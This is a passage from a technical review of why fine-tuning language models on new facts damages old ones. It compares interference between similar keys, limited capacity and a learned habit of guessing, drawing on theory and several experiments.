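The factor ‖W*‖², the squared length of the smallest matrix that fits everything, greatly weakens this result for stored facts. If N facts have perpendicular keys and values of length one, ‖W*‖² equals N. After N random draws, about one per fact, the bound is 10. A matrix of zeros has an error of 0.5, so the bound is uninformative until training has drawn each fact about 20 times on average. The same factor multiplies the result for random orders without repetition. By these theorems, forgetting stays small in a long sequence when one matrix of moderate size fits every task, as it can when the tasks follow a common rule. Random biographies follow no common rule, and every new person adds to ‖W*‖². The random-key estimate describes them better. It predicts that old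 facts keep losing signal as new ones arrive, even in random order, unless training returns to them.

### What carries over to nonlinear networks

Evron and colleagues point out that their results also apply to very wide networks in the neural tangent kernel regime, where the weights move so little during training that the output is nearly linear in them. Here the gradient of the output with respect to all the weights plays the role of the key, and the overlap between two facts' gradients determines how much one fact disturbs the other. A large model trained for many steps on new facts can move well outside this regime.

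Some qualitative results also appear in ordinary deep networks. Ramasesh and colleagues found little forgetting between image tasks that were either very similar or very different, in line with the angle result for one pass. Lesort and colleagues made each task a random subset of classes and found that forgetting decreased as the number of tasks grew, even under plain gradient descent. Evron and colleagues conclude from this that benchmarks with random task orders may understate forgetting, because real data often change gradually. The turning keys are an extreme case of this.

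*Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2026) proves a version of the repair by repetition for networks in which multiplying every weight by a number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number. If one setting of the weights separates the classes in all the tasks, each full cycle through the tasks shrinks the distance to the set of such settings by at least a constant factor. The proof requires weights that are already near that set, whereas in a linear memory the distance shrinks from any starting point.

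The exact projection depends on a linear model and squared loss. In a deep network, many weight settings fit the new facts, and which one gradient descent reaches depends on its path and step size, not only on the distance from the start. With cross-entropy, training has no finite endpoint even for a single matrix, because the loss keeps falling as the scores grow. Evron and colleagues show that a very weak pull towards the previous weights restores a projection in linear two-class problems, up to the overall scale of the weights. Training then moves to the nearest weights that give every new example a margin of at least 1, and if the current weights already do so, they don't change.

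The estimate 1 − N/d also assumes fixed, random keys and a single matrix. For the layer of 4,096 memories that Geva and colleagues examined, it implies that learning 100 new facts would remove about 2.4% of an old fact's signal. If fine-tuning on that many facts causes much larger losses, then the keys overlap more than random ones do, or the damage comes from changes elsewhere in the network.

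## Does learning new facts damage old ones in language models?

Experiments on whole language models can't test the random-key estimate directly, because they count wrong answers instead of measuring signal. But they show that learning new facts makes a model fail on old ones, often far more than the estimate would suggest, and they show when in training this happens.

### Establishing what the model already knew

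In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) developed a method for sorting facts by how well a model knows them, which later studies adopted. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model that had been pretrained but not yet fine-tuned, and EntityQuestions, a set of short questions based on the Wikidata database, typically about where a place is or who someone married.

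The choice of worked examples in a prompt affects a model's answer, so they put each question to the model after ten different sets of four examples. Each time they recorded the answer the model reached by taking the most likely token at every step, and then drew 16 more answers at random from its predicted probabilities. This gave 170 answers per question, which they used to sort the facts into four groups:

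| Group | Most likely answer | Randomly drawn answers |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Right with all ten sets of examples | Not needed |
| Maybe known | Right with some sets | Not needed |
| Weakly known | Never right | Right at least once |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right |

About a third of the facts were unknown. For instance, the model always named Ernest Holmes as the founder of Science of Mind, but it never placed Benedict in Hubbard County, answering Louisiana or New Mexico instead. The "unknown" label seems reliable, because when the researchers later fine-tuned the model on one group at a time, none of the resulting models got more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions right.

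The test questions were about different people and places from the training questions, so fine-tuning could not teach the model their answers. A fine-tuned model that scored lower than another was therefore failing on facts that the original model knew. For this reason, Gekhman and colleagues use test accuracy as a stand-in for hallucination.

### Are the new facts to blame, or the training?

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 6,142 questions with their answers, and varied the share of unknown facts among them from none to all. They compared models at the early stop, when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, usually after five to ten epochs (passes through the training set), and after 50 epochs, when the model answered every training question correctly.

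Test accuracy fell as the share of unknown facts rose, however long training lasted. But a set with more unknown facts also has fewer known ones, so the drop might have come from training on fewer known facts. Removing the unknown facts from each set and training on the rest made almost no difference with early stopping. After 50 epochs, the models that had learned the unknown facts were less accurate than those trained without them, and the gap grew with the share of unknown facts.

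In another test, they used a training set in which half the questions were unknown to the model, and changed the answers to those questions to "I don't know". With the real answers, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the early stop to 38.8% after 50 epochs. With the changed answers, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions at the early stop and 55.6% after 50 epochs, and 61.8% of its answers were correct at both points. It therefore answered 36.3% and then 34.4% of all test questions correctly. The loss from long training was about half as large as with the real answers, but the model also declined to answer many questions that it would otherwise have got right.

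Kaplan and colleagues repeated the experiment on open models, using only highly known and unknown facts. They trained on 8,000 of each, from four types of question, such as the country a place is in or the language of a work, and tested the models on held-out highly known facts of the same types. Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion weights learned the question format within one or two epochs, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. As it began to learn the unknown facts, held-out accuracy fell by about 15 points, then levelled off once the model had learned nearly all of them. The gradient formula predicts this pattern, because the push on old facts vanishes when the new facts leave no residual.

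Without the unknown facts, accuracy on the held-out facts stayed stable throughout and ended at 95.8%, versus 78.0% when they were included. Two larger models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion, ended at 85–86% with the unknown facts and 95–97% without them. Accuracy fell somewhat less in these models, but the decline followed the same course.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained their own transformer, with eight layers and 44 million weights, on synthetic biographies of 64,000 invented people. Each person had a birth date, a birthplace, a university, a field of study, an employer and a current city. They wrote 25 sentence patterns for each attribute and, for each person, kept five of them for testing, so that the model could not do well on the test by repeating a memorised sentence.

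Fine-tuning this model on new people badly damaged its knowledge of the old ones. To test whether any further training would do the same, the researchers pretrained a model on 128,000 people, 8,000 of whom appeared eight times as often as the rest. The model learned the frequent people well and got about half of the others' attributes right. The researchers then fine-tuned it on the less frequent people, and its accuracy on them rose to nearly 70% without the sudden collapse that new people caused. The model still learned a good deal during this fine-tuning, but about people whose attributes it already partly knew.

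### How much is lost, and which facts go first

Gekhman and colleagues summarised their runs in a linear equation. They measured, after every epoch, which training facts the model had learned, and fitted

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (learned known facts) − 8.3 × (learned unknown facts),

where each quantity in brackets is a fraction of the whole training set and accuracy is in percentage points. Learning unknown facts that make up a tenth of the training set thus goes with a loss of about 0.8 points. The equation accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy.

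The straight line is a good approximation. If all the training facts are unknown and the model learns every one, the equation predicts 28.6% accuracy, and the measured accuracy was 25.8%. With half the facts unknown, it predicts 36.4%, and the measured accuracy was 38.8%. All the runs used the same number of facts, so the slope describes the effect of changing the mixture of known and unknown facts and can't be used to predict the effect of training on ten times as many new facts.

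These percentages understate the damage to facts the model knew well, because the test set also includes many questions it could never answer. The next table separates these groups and compares a model that learned only unknown facts with one that trained only on highly known facts.

| Test facts | Only unknown facts, early stop | Only unknown facts, 50 epochs | Only highly known facts, 50 epochs |
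|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 95.6% | 55.8% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 52.9% | 36.6% | 58.8% |
| Weakly known | 6.5% | 12.2% | 8.5% |
| Unknown | 0.6% | 3.2% | 0.7% |

After 50 epochs of training on unknown facts, the model gave wrong answers for more than 40% of the facts it had previously got right with every set of examples. With early stopping, it still answered nearly all of them correctly.

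Kaplan and colleagues found that fine-tuning reduced accuracy more on less firmly known facts. In their small Qwen model, accuracy on maybe-known facts fell from about 64% to 43%, a loss of 21 points, while accuracy on highly known facts fell by about 13 points. In the two larger models, maybe-known facts lost 18–19 points and highly known facts 11–12. We would expect this if less firmly known facts have smaller margins.

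Accuracy on weakly known facts, however, fell from about 16% to 4–5% after training on highly known facts alone, but only to about 14% after training that included unknown facts. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that training on highly known facts may strengthen a way of recalling facts that works poorly for weakly known ones. So the known-only control is a good baseline for well-known facts, but it can harm recall of weakly known ones.

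The damage also extends to types of question that aren't in the training set. Gekhman and colleagues tested seven of these types, including who wrote a book and who founded a company. Fitting the same equation to these questions gave a gain of 3.2 for known facts and a loss of 3.0 for unknown ones. The loss is less than half as large as on the trained types, as we would expect if keys for different types of question overlap less. Gekhman and colleagues favour another explanation, that training on unknown facts teaches the model to answer when it doesn't know, but their experiment can't distinguish between the two.

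Most fine-tuning data are not lists of bare facts. Kaplan and colleagues also trained the small Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions with model responses, where facts appear only in passing. Accuracy on held-out facts ended 7.4 points below the highest level in any of their runs and 2.6 points below where it had started. The loss was smaller than in the experiment with 8,000 unknown facts, but it came from ordinary instruction data that had not been chosen for its new facts.

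### Old facts can fail before the new ones are learned

Models learn unknown facts more slowly than known ones. At the early stopping point, Gekhman and colleagues' models had learned most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. In a single matrix, this would happen because a known fact starts with a small residual and an unknown one with a large residual. Stopping early protects the old facts largely because the model has not yet learned the new ones, so it doesn't help someone who wants the model to have both.

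In the two-fact example, every step moved the old answer c times as much as the new one, so damage and learning happened together. The decline that Kaplan and colleagues measured roughly fits this pattern. But in Zucchet and colleagues' experiment, the model's knowledge of the 64,000 old people collapsed within the first few hundred steps, while it learned very little about the new people. The collapse was deeper when there were more new people. The loss on old people rose to nearly the level of a model that knows which answers are common but nothing about any individual, although some old answers stayed correct. The new facts began to take hold only much later.

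Once the model had learned about the people in its training data, it also gave confident but wrong answers about people it had never seen. Zucchet and colleagues argue that fine-tuning must first undo this misplaced confidence, which takes many steps, and that the old knowledge degrades in the meantime.

A linear memory, which stores facts in a single matrix, suggests how this could happen. Suppose it trains on 1,000 new facts together, and every pair of new keys has an overlap of 0.1. Gradient descent then corrects an error shared by all the new facts about 110 times as fast as an error specific to one of them, because every key contributes to correcting the shared error. Old keys probably also lie partly along the direction the new keys share, so their answers could shift long before the matrix has learned any particular new fact. Zucchet and colleagues did not test this, and the linear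 calculation leaves out the softmax, which turns scores into confidence.

It is not clear why Kaplan and colleagues saw no such early collapse. One epoch in their experiment was about 1,000 steps, and held-out accuracy was still rising during the first one or two. Half of their training set was known facts, which may have kept the model more stable, though Zucchet and colleagues found that replaying data about previously learned people reduced the final loss of knowledge without preventing the early drop. The model in the biography experiment also differed in having learned only biographies. Its keys were all names built from the same lists of first, middle and last names, so a new person's name could resemble thousands of old ones.

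Zucchet and colleagues also investigated which part of the transformer was responsible. The attention patterns, the weights that determine how much each token draws on the others, stayed very stable during fine-tuning on new people, so the model probably still attended to the name when it predicted an attribute. The attention layers could still have contributed to the damage, because they also contain matrices that transform the information they copy, and those can change while the patterns stay the same.

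The researchers then left out attention. They trained a small network with one hidden layer of 256 neurons on 8,192 pairs of random keys and values, with 64 numbers in each key and 30 possible values. When they fine-tuned it on new pairs, it lost old pairs quickly and learned the new ones more slowly, as the transformer did. It also reproduced the contrast with further training on old pairs. Its results match the transformer's in shape, which is good evidence that a feed-forward memory is enough to cause the effect.

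However, this small network was crowded, with 32 stored pairs for every hidden neuron, and two random keys of 64 numbers typically overlap by about 0.125. We can't tell from it whether a network with fewer pairs per neuron, or with better separated keys, would forget as quickly.

In a longer experiment, Zucchet and colleagues divided the 64,000 people into groups and trained the model on one group after another. Later groups were easier to learn, but the model forgot much faster than it learned. Forgetting was milder once the learning rate had fallen very low, and accuracy on old groups sometimes improved again without retraining on them. By then the model was also learning more slowly, as a linear memory would, and in some runs it was more accurate on the second-to-last group than on the last.

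### Twenty facts, one after another

In the experiments so far, each model learned its new facts in one mixed batch. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) instead wrote twenty invented facts into Qwen3-4B one at a time, and each new fact changed weights that the earlier ones had already changed. One was that a metal named Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. Most of the facts contradicted ordinary knowledge like this, and without help the original model answered only 4% of the questions about them correctly.

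The researchers trained each fact in one of two ways. With repeated statements, the model saw the same sentence repeatedly in two formats. With varied examples, it saw 24 texts, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. The researchers then asked the model new questions, some of which required it to use the fact. For Zorvathine, one question was whether a vessel made of it would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Strict grading accepted only the right conclusion, while lenient grading also accepted an answer that merely stated the fact.

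Immediately after the model was trained on one fact, its lenient accuracy was 26–28 points above its strict accuracy if the training used repeated statements, but only 3–4 points above if it used varied examples. Repetition had taught the model to recite the fact more than to use it. Training eight times as long on the repeated sentence did not consistently improve the harder answers.

The larger difference appeared when the researchers retested the first nineteen facts after training on the twentieth. Strict accuracy was 1% with repeated statements and 46% with varied examples. On a second set of invented facts, it was 2.9% and 36.8%. They also tried distillation, in which the model learns to imitate a copy of itself that has the fact in its prompt. Accuracy after distillation was 13% when the imitation used answers the copy had written in advance, and 27% or 31%, depending on the loss,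 when it used answers the learning model wrote itself. None of these matched direct training on varied examples.

These comparisons trained every fact in a stream the same way, so they can't show whether varied examples made the earlier facts more robust or the later ones less harmful. To test these effects separately, O'Neill and colleagues trained the model on one of 24 original facts, then on the same ten later facts, and varied the training method for the original and later facts independently. The table gives strict accuracy on the original fact after the model had trained on all ten later facts.

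| Training of the original fact | Later facts as repeated statements | Later facts as varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Changing the later facts from repeated to varied raised accuracy on the original fact by an average of 37.6 points (95% confidence interval 28.9 to 46.3). Changing the original fact changed accuracy by −2.4 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the interference formula, the later facts are also mostly responsible, because their residuals set the size of the push.

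It is unclear whether variety itself protects old facts, because O'Neill and colleagues did not hold the size of the weight change constant. Repeated statements changed the weights more than varied examples did in the same number of steps. This is expected, since steps in the same direction add up in full, while 24 equal steps at right angles to one another move the weights only about five times as far as one step. The smaller total movement may explain part of the advantage of varied examples. Twenty writes with varied examples also lowered the model's average score on a test of mathematics, general knowledge and following a format from 81.0% to 62.3%, so some of the lost facts may have gone with a broader decline in ability.

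### A test of separating the updates

If overlap causes the damage, preventing successive updates from overlapping might prevent it. O'Neill and colleagues tested this using LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and learns a small correction, BA, to each matrix. A has only a few rows, 16 in this case, and they determine which inputs the correction responds to, as the transpose of the key does in an outer product. A variant called O-LoRA adds a penalty that pushes the rows of each new A towards right angles with the rows of every earlier A.

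As intended, the penalty reduced the average overlap between updates, from 0.0076 to 0.0029 on a scale where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. Strict accuracy on earlier facts, measured here on the questions that require using the fact, was 44.4% without the penalty and 46.7% with it. With three runs of each, this difference isn't a clear gain.

The result is only weak evidence against the overlap account. The inputs to the changed matrices have 2,560 dimensions in this model, and two random sets of 16 directions in that space overlap by 16/2,560, or about 0.006. The updates thus overlapped almost as little as random ones before the penalty had any effect. The old answer also depends on the overlap between the new update and the old key, but the penalty compares the new update with the rows of an earlier A. Those rows need not line up with the key of the fact they helped to store,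 since LoRA usually starts A at random values. Finally, the test changed only attention matrices, although the evidence from Zucchet and colleagues points to the feed-forward layers.

### New answers in the wrong places

A model that has lost an old fact often answers questions about it with a newer fact. Over three runs, O'Neill and colleagues found 54 cases in which the model failed every strict question about a fact after twenty repeated-statement writes. Of the 327 wrong answers to those questions, 225 (68.8%) contained content from a fact the model had learned later.

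The failed facts still affected the model's probabilities. For each fact, O'Neill and colleagues tracked the log-probability of one standard sentence stating it, on a scale from 0 in the original model to 1 immediately after the write. In the 54 failed cases, a median of 69% of the initial gain remained. The researchers note that this doesn't show that the answer could be retrieved. Still, it makes complete erasure unlikely, and it is compatible with a newer answer scoring higher.

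In the cross-entropy formula, each new fact pushes up its own answer for overlapping old keys, which explains how one new answer can spread so widely. If 100 new facts share an answer, that one competing answer gets all 100 pushes, instead of 100 different answers getting one each. The model's errors on old facts should then shift towards the answer that was common in the new data.

Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, report that when their training data leaned towards certain entities, the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model fell back on a few overrepresented answers. It also became more confident and seldom declined to answer. In their main experiment, they trained the model on between 1 and 3,000 new facts that it had previously failed on, and tested it on 21,036 questions they had already sorted into unknown, maybe known and highly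 known.

The experiment used rank-one LoRA corrections in the feed-forward layers, so each matrix changed by a single outer product, which would store one fact in a linear memory. After ten epochs, the model nevertheless gave the right answer for 98% of the 3,000 new facts, probably with the help of the non-linear steps between the corrections.

As the number of new facts grew, the model's accuracy fell on TruthfulQA, a separate multiple-choice test of questions that people often get wrong. Pletenev and colleagues tried adding to the training set either rewordings of the new questions or facts the model already knew. Rewordings helped the model learn faster, and with ten per question it learned 99% of the 3,000 new facts in ten epochs. Known facts better protected what the model knew before. With them, the model lost the fewest correct answers on the test questions and gained the most. But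 with ten known facts for every new one, it learned only 48% of the new facts in the same number of epochs.

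## Is the cause a full model, a habit of guessing, or similar keys?

According to the interference formula, new facts damage old ones whose keys resemble theirs. The experiments so far mostly compared training with and without new facts, and a full model or a habit of guessing could also explain many of the results.

One possible cause is limited capacity: a network has a finite number of weights, so a full model can store new facts only by losing old ones. Another is a habit of guessing. Fine-tuning data pair every question with an answer, whether or not the model had already stored that answer. John Schulman, then at OpenAI, argued in a 2023 lecture that a model trained this way learns to answer regardless of what it has stored.

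Kaplan and colleagues set out what each explanation predicts. If the model is full, forgetting should grow with the number of new facts and spread across all the old ones, whatever the new facts are about. If the cause is a habit of guessing, any set of unknown facts should cause similar forgetting, because each one teaches the model to guess. If the cause is similar keys, the model should forget mainly old facts that resemble the new ones, and new facts with unusual keys should cause almost no forgetting.

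Many findings don't distinguish between the three explanations. For instance, all three predict a result by Ghosal and colleagues, cited in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), that models fine-tuned on widely known facts tend to be more accurate afterwards than models fine-tuned on less popular facts.

### Learning to guess

The best direct evidence for a habit of guessing comes from Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They start from the fact that a model can reduce its loss on a group of unfamiliar questions without learning each answer, by learning which answers such questions usually have. The best "blind guess" is then a single set of probabilities for the whole group. Under cross-entropy, these are the frequencies of the answers in the group.

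Suppose the right answer is B for half of the unfamiliar multiple-choice questions and C for the other half. A model that gives each of the four letters a 25% probability has an average loss of log 4, or 1.39. If it gives B and C 50% each, the loss falls to log 2, or 0.69, although the model still can't answer any of the questions.

Kang and colleagues tested this case on Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They fine-tuned two models. In both models' training data, the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. The answers to unfamiliar questions were also spread evenly for the first model, but were half B and half C for the second. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached 25% for each letter, and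 the second's approached an even split between B and C.

The same pattern appeared on TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions. A model trained on the true answers to all questions gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. A second model, trained with "I don't know" in place of the answers to unfamiliar questions, gave that response more often instead. A third model was trained with the same number of "I don't know" labels, but they were assigned regardless of familiarity, and how often it declined to answer did not depend on familiarity either.

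The researchers also changed the guess through rewards. They trained models by reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own answers instead of showing it correct ones. On MMLU, a right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so random guessing among four letters averages −1.75. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when declining to answer also lost 3 points, but declined when there was no penalty for doing so.

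These experiments explain how a model responds to questions it could never answer, but not why it would fail on questions it used to answer reliably. Both MMLU models still favoured the right letter on familiar questions.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) extended the test to long answers in *Stick to What You Know*. They split the responses in a set of crowd-written conversations into individual claims, and counted a claim as known if the base model, Qwen 3 with 4 billion weights, could recall it consistently when asked in several ways. They rewrote the responses so that all, half or none of the factual claims were known, and fine-tuned the model on each version. Every version contained 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. They asked each fine-tuned model for biographies of 500 people and checked its claims against Wikipedia.

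| Known claims in the training answers | People the model declined to describe | Correct claims | Correct share of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| Half | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| None | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

Each model's training included the same number of refusals, but only the model trained entirely on known claims learned to decline often. Compared with that model, the one trained on an equal mixture made about 1,600 more correct claims and, by the shares in the table, about 4,000 more incorrect ones. So the model trained on the mixture still stated what it knew, but the mixture made it attempt many more biographies, including ones it was bad at, as the habit explanation predicts.

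The evidence has three weaknesses. Training answers with only known claims were also longer, averaging 16.5 claims against 12.6 for answers with no known claims. The experiment covers only one model and one dataset. The biography test does not record which facts the base model knew, so it counts both forgotten facts and bad guesses as wrong claims.

### Invented cities and random identifiers

Kaplan and colleagues ran an experiment where the three explanations predict different results. They fine-tuned the small Qwen 2.5 model on invented answers to one question, "Which country is X located in?" They kept the wording and the type of answer the same and changed only the kind of place name.

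Some of the invented names resembled real ones. The researchers made these by cutting real place names into tokens and recombining the beginnings, middles and ends, so that Bergamo and Pasadena produced Bergadena. They discarded any result that was already a real place name. The other names were random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The researchers assigned each invented place a real country, using each country about equally often.

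The researchers trained the model on between 1,000 and a million of these facts. In every run, the model learned all the new facts and still answered at least 90% of the known training questions correctly. They measured the damage as the drop from peak accuracy on other facts the model already knew well when training began.

Learning a million facts about name-like places caused a loss of 39 points. With identifiers, the loss stayed between 0 and 4 points, however many facts the model learned. At a million facts, the researchers also tried invented country names and identifier-like country labels as answers. The kind of answer made little difference, with losses of 38 to 41 points for name-like places and about 4 points for identifiers across all three kinds.

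They then built two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two tokens of each invented name with tokens from the identifiers. To measure similarity, they computed the cosine between each name's hidden state, the vector that represents it inside the model, and the hidden states of real cities. They also trained a simple classifier to recognise real cities from their hidden states. They made both measurements on the model before any fine-tuning.

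| New place names | Mean cosine with real cities | Probability of "city" from the classifier | Points lost after 10,000 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 29% | 2.1 |
| Invented names, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 50% | 3.8 |
| Invented names, one token replaced | 0.64 | 62% | 7.2 |
| Invented names | 0.71 | 71% | 10.3 |

The loss rises with similarity at every level. All four models learned the same number of unknown facts with the same kind of answer, so neither capacity nor a general habit of guessing predicts the differences in loss. This is the strongest evidence that similar keys cause forgetting, although it comes from one type of question and one small model.

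### What happens to the old hidden states

The formulas for interference assume that old keys don't move. Kaplan and colleagues checked how far the hidden states of old places moved during training on 10,000 new facts. They measured this at the 14th of the model's 28 layers, as one minus the cosine between a place's hidden states before and after training.

This distance reached about 5% within the first epoch, whether the new places had identifiers or name-like names. It then stayed there with identifiers but rose to about 11% with names. These are substantial changes, since a distance of 5% corresponds to turning a vector by about 18 degrees, and 11% to about 27 degrees. In a third run with name-like places, the researchers penalized changes in the model's output probabilities, and the distance again stayed near 5%. They attribute the first 5% to learning the question format and the rest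 to interference.

The old places moved relative to one another. Without the penalty, the cosine between two old places changed by about 0.07 on average, compared with 0.02 with it. The cosine between old and new places fell by about 0.09, so training pushed the two groups apart.

It isn't clear how much of the forgetting this movement causes. If an old fact's key turned 27 degrees and nothing else changed, a linear memory would still return 89% of the fact's signal. But the moved key would also pick up crosstalk from other facts, and the matrix that reads it has changed too. The same training steps cause both the movement and the wrong answers, so finding them together doesn't show that one causes the other.

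### How the damage should grow with many facts

Kaplan and colleagues also extended the single-step formula to many new facts. For an old fact with margin m, they estimate the probability of forgetting as

P(forget) ≈ g( m / (η√(S/d)) ), where S = M × (mean squared key overlap).

Here M is the number of new facts, η is the learning rate, d is the dimension of the vectors, and g is a function that falls as its input grows.

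The expression under m is the typical size of the disturbance. Each new fact changes the score of a wrong answer by η times the answer side times the key overlap. If the output vectors of the answers are random, the answer side is equally likely to be positive or negative, with a typical size of 1/√d. Because their signs are random, the changes partly cancel, and the typical square of their total is the sum of their squares, as in a random walk. After M facts, the squared disturbance is therefore about η²/d times S, the sum of the squared overlaps.

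An old fact is lost when the disturbance exceeds its margin. The number of new facts and their similarity affect the disturbance only through S, so doubling every overlap does as much harm as learning four times as many facts. Quadrupling the dimension halves the disturbance. Doubling a fact's margin doubles the disturbance it can withstand, which fits the finding that fine-tuning does more damage to less firmly known facts.

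The disturbance grows in proportion to the learning rate, but only because the derivation counts one gradient step per fact. When training continues until the model has learned the new facts, as it did in these experiments, a lower rate may only spread the same disturbance over more steps, as in the two-fact example.

The derivation depends on several other simplifications, most of which Kaplan and colleagues state themselves:

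- The keys stay fixed, although the hidden states measurably moved.
- Every new fact has a different answer, and none has the same answer as the old fact. In the experiments, many places shared a country.
- The output vectors point in random directions.
- The model does not initially concentrate its guesses for the new questions on a few answers.
- The disturbance follows a bell curve, which the researchers call a heuristic step.

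The assumption about guesses is doubtful here. If a model has learned that the answer is always one of about 200 countries, then the probabilities it gives the average country over a million questions add up to about 5,000. The derivation needs this sum to stay below a modest constant.

The formula correctly ranks the four kinds of name in the table, which all have the same number of facts. But it fails when we use the measured cosines to compare experiments of different sizes. For a million identifiers with a mean cosine of 0.45, S is at least 200,000. For 10,000 invented names, S can't exceed 10,000, because no cosine is greater than one. So the formula predicts more forgetting from the million identifiers, but they caused a loss of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the 10,000 names.

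This may be because the cosine overstates the relevant overlap. Hidden states of quite different texts often share a large common component. Changes that act through this component affect all the new questions alike, so they depend only on the average error over the new facts. That average shrinks once the model gives each country about the right total probability. If identifiers share little else with cities, they should cause little interference despite a cosine of 0.45. Centring the hidden states, as Melchior and Wiskott did with their inputs, would remove the common component and might make the two results agree.

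### How many facts fit in a network

Lack of capacity would be a good explanation if a million facts took up much of the model. To estimate how much a model can store, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models from scratch on biographies of up to 20 million invented people and calculated the minimum number of bits needed to store what each model had learned. Models of many sizes stored about 2 bits per weight after a thousand exposures to each fact, and about 1 after a hundred. At 2 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights could store about 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and all English textbooks. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines their result with a later estimate of about 3.6 bits to give a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight.

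We can apply their method to the identifier experiment. There are about 4.3 billion possible identifiers, so specifying which million the training set uses takes about 12 bits per identifier. Specifying one of 200 countries takes another 7.6 bits. A million facts therefore need about 20 million bits, roughly 1% of the capacity of a model with 1.5 billion weights. Invented names would need a similar amount, since the countries are the same and the names are short.

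Limited capacity alone should therefore cause little damage with either kind of name, even if the model was already full. It could explain the small loss from identifiers but not the 39-point loss. The calculation is rough, because pretraining text contains much that isn't useful knowledge. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven useless tokens with every useful one, models stored 20 times less useful knowledge at a hundred exposures. That result probably reflects how well a model learns from mixed text more than how much room it has for a clean set of new facts.

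The transformer in the experiments by Zucchet and colleagues had learned biographies of 64,000 people. If each biography takes about 60 bits, as similar ones do in Allen-Zhu and Li's data, all of them together took up only about 0.1 bits per weight, so lack of room did not cause the model's early collapse.

Their smaller network without attention may have been nearly full before fine-tuning began. Its 8,192 pairs take about 40,000 bits to store, or about 1.7 bits for each of its roughly 24,000 weights. Its forgetting may therefore have had a partly different cause from the transformer's.

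Nichani and colleagues prove that a d-by-d matrix can store close to d² facts, apart from logarithmic factors, if the keys are random and every fact has a different answer. With d = 1,000, that is on the order of a million facts before the reduction from logarithmic factors. When many facts share an answer, the capacity may fall to about d. A two-layer feed-forward network with m hidden neurons can store about md facts.

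These theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but fine-tuning only on new facts may not find them, as the two-fact example showed. A model with spare capacity can keep the old facts, but only if something in its training favours keeping them.

### When the model really is full

Marek, Cho and colleagues (*Forgetting in Language Models*, 2026) studied what happens when a model has no spare capacity. They trained a language model with only 6 million weights on English text and then fine-tuned it on Spanish. One version was pretrained on 20 tokens per weight, a standard amount for efficient training, and another on 17,000. During fine-tuning, they used a form of replay, adding a penalty for changes in the model's predictions on text it had generated itself.

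With this penalty, the lightly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The heavily trained model improved at Spanish only by losing some of its English, and the strength of the penalty set the balance between the two. The researchers also trained the same small model on mixtures of English and Spanish from the start until it stopped improving. No mixture gave low loss in both languages, so the conflict did not come only from learning them in sequence.

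In another experiment, Marek and colleagues gave every model the same target loss on Spanish. With a weak penalty, all the models reached it, but they forgot a lot of English. With a strong penalty, small or heavily trained models failed to reach it even after 100 epochs. Among models that were equally good at English before fine-tuning, larger ones forgot less.

The researchers inferred how full their models were from the models' size and their loss on the pretraining text, without measuring stored information directly. Almost all these models had at most 46 million weights, and the tests measured how well they predicted text, not whether they recalled particular facts. Heavy pretraining may also make a model harder to fine-tune for reasons other than lack of space. Still, the results from mixed training make limited capacity the most likely explanation in this case.

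The case could matter in practice, because developers train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per weight so that they need little compute to run. Such a model may have little room left. The bit counts above suggest that it would need to lose only a small part of its stored knowledge to learn a modest number of new facts, but much more to learn a whole new language.

### Where the explanations overlap

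For well-known facts in a model with spare capacity, similar keys are the best-supported explanation. A habit of guessing better explains confident answers to questions whose answers the model never learned. Lack of capacity becomes important when a small, heavily trained model has to learn a lot of new material. More than one cause can apply at once.

The identifier experiment rules out a habit of guessing that spreads equally to all questions, but it does not completely separate habit from similar keys. A model could learn to guess only about things that look like ordinary place names, which would damage its recall of facts about real cities more when the new names resembled them. Identifiers have a recognisable format, so the model could confine whatever it learned from them to that format. The four levels of similarity have the same problem, because replacing tokens in invented names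 makes them both less similar to real cities and easier to recognise as artificial.

In an associative memory, a habit of guessing would itself be a form of interference. Gradient descent quickly corrects the errors that new facts share, which may explain the early collapse in Zucchet and colleagues' experiment. This correction would add the average new answer to the weights along the direction that the new keys have in common. That average is the blind guess Kang and colleagues describe, and the change would also add it to the output for old keys that lie partly along the same direction.

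A model's wrong answers could help distinguish blind guessing from interference by individual facts. If the model guesses blindly, it should give the new answers in proportion to their overall frequency, whatever the question. If individual facts interfere, it should more often answer an old question with the answer from the new facts most similar to it. Most of the wrong answers that O'Neill and colleagues recorded contained content from later facts, which points to interference by individual facts. However, their twenty facts covered different subjects and had no shared set of answers from which the model could learn a blind guess.

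## Are the old facts erased or only hidden?

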